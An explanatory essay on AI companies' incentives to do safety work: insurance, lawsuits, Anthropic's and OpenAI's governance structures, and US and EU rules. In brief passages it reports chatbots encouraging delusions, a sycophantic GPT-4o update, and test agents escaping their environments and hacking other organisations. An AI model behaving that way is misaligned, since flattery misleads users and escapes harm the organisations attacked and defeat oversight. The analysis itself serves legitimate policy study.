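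Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would cut the expected losses of each of five AI developers by $4 million. No developer will pay for it alone, although it would cut their combined losses by $20 million. An insurer that covered all five would fund it, but five insurers that each covered one developer would not, which is why *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a single specialised insurer over a competitive market. Even that insurer would have no financial reason to prevent losses it didn't have to cover, such as untraceable harm that the law didn't make developers pay for.

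### Lawsuits and the products they changed

Courts can make a company pay for harm it causes to other people, and AI companies now face many lawsuits that seek this. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has strong protections for different age groups. No court has decided these cases, and it is too early to attribute any change in ChatGPT to them.

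Earlier lawsuits from families probably helped change products. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI, and the company introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them in November 2025, about a year after a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. Newspapers, lawmakers and regulators were also pressing both companies by then, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

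Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion, according to Futurism, but the winning bid for its platform in December was a little over $32 million. Character.AI says the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The bankruptcy followed lawsuits over the deaths of young users, but the lawsuits may not have caused it. It also shows the limits of suing a small company. If a court awarded families $200 million, a company with $32 million in assets couldn't pay them in full, unless they could also collect from a richer company that was involved.

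Meta can afford to pay much more. In August 2026 it agreed to settle claims by American states that it had harmed children and made its platforms addictive. The case was about Instagram and Facebook rather than AI chatbots, and the settlement still needed a court's approval, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026). *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) reports that Meta must pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if its rivals adopt comparable protections, for a maximum of $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026).

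Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but it settled less than ten days after a trial began. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, calling this "proof that the prospect of paying real money works." It also reports that others doubt whether much will change. $1.2 billion a year is only about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

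The required product changes may therefore matter more than the money. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta* lists a default limit of 120 minutes a day for teenagers across both platforms, no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and prompts that let them turn off autoplay and personalised feeds. Meta had four to six months to introduce these protections, so the deadline was only just approaching in early December 2026.

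Meta agreed to even stricter daily limits only if TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable ones, according to News From The States. Otherwise, a teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram could switch to TikTok, and Meta would lose her attention without her spending any less time on her phone.

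## Whether ownership rules and laws protect safety work that does not pay

Some safety work brings a company no benefit from customers, investors or courts. A company might still do it if its shareholders couldn't punish the directors for the expense, or if a law required it. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual ownership rules that limit what investors can demand. In 2026, California, the White House and the European Union also began to pressure AI companies.

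### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's main business. Anthropic explains in its prospectus that its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the company's public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

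Delaware's General Corporation Law sets no weights for the three. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no conflict of interest and choose an option that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board could therefore adopt the $10,000 safeguard from the earlier example, which saves the company $4,000 and other people $50,000. It could also reject it because the company needs the money to keep up with a rival. A court would probably accept either decision, so directors can give almost any weight *w* to the interests of outsiders.

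Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Reuters expected Anthropic's value to be about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and 2% of that is $30 billion. Once Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, anyone with $2 million to invest, including a charity, could sue over its public purpose. But the charity would have to show that the directors were uninformed or had a conflict of interest, or that no sensible person could have approved their decision.

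Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Even if Google were a public benefit corporation, Fernando, the Spanish engineer whose phone number Gemini gave to strangers, would have to rely on ordinary privacy or negligence law.

The legal form therefore mostly helps directors who already want to spend money on safety. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, notes that this form protects them from investor lawsuits. The head of such a company also can't use the excuse that the law required her to put profit first.

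### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

A law that permits directors to protect outsiders does little if the directors don't want to, so Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes it as a purpose trust, which means the trustees run it to achieve an aim rather than to benefit particular people. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors.

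The prospectus divides Anthropic's shares into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% of general votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for three of the seven directors |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the other four directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
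| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders' majority comes from a single Class F share with no financial value. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a founder could give away 98% of her other shares and keep her say in how the Class F share votes. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. It disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and the founders can choose to give it up ten years after the company goes public.

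Public investors therefore can't force Anthropic to spend less or more on safety, but the founders are free to change their minds.

The trust has power over who sits on the board but very little over what the company does. Just before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as able to block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Any blocking power they have therefore probably doesn't cover an ordinary decision to train or release a model. The board may not make that decision either. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, said in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that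 he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement that executives defer to the board on it.

Suppose the question does reach the board, and the trust's four directors want to delay a model for three months while the founders' three want to release it. The delay wins four to three. But according to 凤凰网, if the trust nominates someone for one particular seat of its four, or tries to remove that seat's holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let employees decide.

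If the director in that seat sided with the founders, the release would go ahead, and the trust couldn't replace her if both the nominating committee and the staff objected. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Mowshowitz similarly concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

It is hard to predict which side employees would take. Many own shares that could lose value during a long delay, but nearly a tenth of the staff signed the petition about pacing AI development. Some of them took the job because of the company's stated concern for safety.

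The trust's majority on the board has also been fragile. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that Anthropic announced the majority in April 2026 and that Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, left in May. His seat was still empty in late October, which left three directors from the trust and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the rules in force that month let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. He could therefore have had the deciding vote in a dispute about whether he should release a model.

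### Whether the trust has cost Anthropic anything

There is no publicly known case of the trust making Anthropic act against its commercial interest. Well before the prospectus, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that the company hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic has since refused the Pentagon's terms and paused some of its training, but nothing public suggests the trust had to insist on either. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind, and the trustees did not publicly object.

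The trust's power to replace most of the board can have an effect even if it is never used, because executives may drop a reckless plan before anyone else hears of it. Outsiders would also see no use of the power if the trustees agreed with everything management did. Minutes of a meeting at which the trust's directors opposed a profitable launch would help to distinguish the two cases.

The trustees' backgrounds give some reason to doubt that they would object to a dangerous model. They are a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. One seat is empty. None of the trustees is an alignment researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Kingston also sees little expertise in the danger of losing control of AI, although he notes that Bernanke endorsed a book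 about that danger. General governance experts could still ask hard questions, but they would depend more on what the company's researchers told them.

The trustees' independence is another difficulty. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been fully independent as a trustee, but trustees who can hope for a well-paid job at the company have a reason not to annoy its managers, even if they own no shares.

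### When guardians use their power

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School studied companies in which guardians of a social mission can overrule investors. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), they found only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the business that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever gave that business permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off all its ice-cream brands.

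OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. Fried argues that the directors damaged the cause they meant to protect, because Altman stayed while many people who worried about safety left.

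The dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a board can put safety first because, as Stokel-Walker notes, an independent review found that it was prompted by a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. But the dismissal does show that the right to remove a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff will follow him to a rival. Anthropic has now given its employees a formal vote on one of the trust's directors, so a similar revolt there could succeed without anybody threatening to resign.

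Fried prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors can end the trust. He expects trustees to back down if investors strongly oppose a plan. That would benefit investors but weaken the trust when safety costs the most. Investors may be unlikely to end the trust, though, because 凤凰网 puts the required majority at 85% of ordinary shareholders, so owners of slightly more than 15% could block the move. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders together own about 10% of the company.

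Three companies are too few to support a general rule, and people only notice guardians who fight in public. Fried says that Anthropic's arrangement would need to work for 10 or 15 years before others might copy it.

### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Since the restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has owned 26% of the company and has had the right to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the restructuring because they supervise charities, but they let it proceed on conditions.

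One condition lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee demand changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Another requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. This goes further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. A board that followed this condition couldn't reject the $10,000 safeguard merely to save the company $6,000.

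The attorneys general can enforce these conditions without owning any shares, though a parent whose child has been harmed by ChatGPT can't. They answer to voters, who may care about harm to strangers. But they have many other cases and depend partly on OpenAI for information. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure makes it difficult to go public, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement.

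Most directors of the Foundation, which is supposed to check the company, also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a charity law expert, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, another Foundation director, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

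The Foundation also benefits from the company's success, because the money it plans to give away comes from its OpenAI shares. Anthropic's trust has no such shares. A Foundation director who halts a profitable model may reduce the budget for cleaner indoor air or medical research. She could find that decision harder if she thinks the loss falls on the Foundation's beneficiaries rather than on investors.

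Day to day, OpenAI's internal safety group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Altman, or someone he designates makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the Foundation's committee then has to notice a problem and step in. It is not publicly known to have done so, and Aprill points out that companies don't have to reveal much about how their boards work.

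### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Meta have no comparable guardian. They are ordinary companies, whose directors have to justify their decisions by the benefit to shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should also consider the harm Meta did to the rest of the economy, because most of its shareholders had other investments there. A Delaware court dismissed the case, holding that the directors' duty was to make Meta itself valuable.

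Boards can usually justify safety spending under this rule by describing it as an investment, since almost any safety measure might eventually help a company's reputation, hiring or relations with regulators. Courts rarely second-guess such decisions. The rule matters most when a leader openly says she expects the company never to recover the money.

Founders can also protect unprofitable work at an ordinary company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting rights at Meta, and Google's founders hold about half of its votes. Meta has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite complaints from many investors. Zuckerberg could have used the same control to pay for a lot of unprofitable safety research. Microsoft has no controlling founder, so its managers have to satisfy a broader group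 of shareholders.

Companies' past behaviour doesn't closely match these structures. In 2024 a nonprofit with a duty to its mission controlled OpenAI, yet OpenAI was losing safety staff while Google DeepMind, part of an ordinary company, was adding them. Money probably mattered more than legal form, since even a board that is free to ignore profit needs enough cash to keep operating.

### What outside rules add

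Laws can apply to all of these companies at once. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Developers that don't comply face civil penalties.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments about AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". On 3 December, the White House said that six signers had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX; Microsoft is not among them.

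Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety teams, so the first commitment may change more at SpaceX, whose xAI business has had only a small one. The commitment could also make dissolving a safety team more awkward for a company. But a company can keep a team and ignore its advice, so the announcement does not replace giving that team the power to delay a launch.

Auditors would be more useful if they could see unreleased models and internal incident reports, and publish what they found. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until then, each company can largely decide what a good audit would examine. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, an arrangement that served the public badly when TRUSTe certified websites.

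Unlike the accord, the European Union's AI Act is binding. It requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

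At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $67 billion a year, so the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion. If the company put the chance of that fine at 10%, the expected cost would be $200 million, or roughly one day's revenue. So the company might not delay an important model just to avoid a fine, though losing the right to sell in Europe would cost it much more.

The Commission hasn't yet fully used these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over AI agents that got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the law has a serious gap, because a system that OpenAI was only testing carried out a real attack on Hugging Face.

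#### Why motive matters less under a rule

A legal duty turns harm to strangers into a cost for the company. Without a law, a company adopts the $10,000 safeguard only if 4 + 50*w* > 10. Now suppose a regulator has a 30% chance of catching a company that leaves the safeguard out, and would fine it $25,000. The safeguard then also saves the company an expected $7,500, and the condition becomes

4 + 7.5 + 50*w* > 10.

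This is true even if *w* is zero. A company will adopt the safeguard whether it cares a great deal about strangers or not at all, so we can't tell from this decision how much it cares. The strangers avoid $50,000 of harm in either case.

The rule also helps a company that wanted the safeguard but would have lost profit to a less careful rival. If the rival must adopt the safeguard too, most of that loss disappears. Anthropic's position fits this reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow its development alone, because it thinks any slowdown has to apply across the industry.

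Motive still matters where a rule is vague or inspectors are unlikely to look. It also affects which rules a company lobbies for. A company's support for a strict duty it would find expensive to meet is stronger evidence of its motive than its obedience to a duty it couldn't avoid.

#### When compliance replaces judgement

Critics of detailed safety rules worry that people will check only whether a system passed the required tests, not whether it is safe. Suppose a law lists 20 tests, and a researcher notices a model behaving strangely in a way that none of them covers. Before the law, her manager might have had to consider the problem itself, but now he can answer that the model is compliant. Her team may also be too busy preparing audit documents to investigate further.

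OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users gives some support to this worry. No law was involved, but the company trusted favorable measurements over its testers' unease. An auditor with a fixed checklist from early 2025 would quite possibly have approved the update.

Penalties can also weaken people's sense of obligation. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centres, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for extra time, and it stayed high after the fines ended. An AI company that regards a fine as the price of a risky launch might behave similarly. But the day-care fine was small, and a company is less likely than a parent to have been acting out of guilt before the fine.

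The objection is stronger against checklists than against legal duties in general. A rule can require a company to look for new dangers and explain its reasoning, and it can protect employees who report a problem that no test has found. OpenAI's safety committee can also use its own judgement and stop a model that meets every threshold. This power will help only if the committee learns of the danger in time and its members are willing to halt a launch despite passing results.
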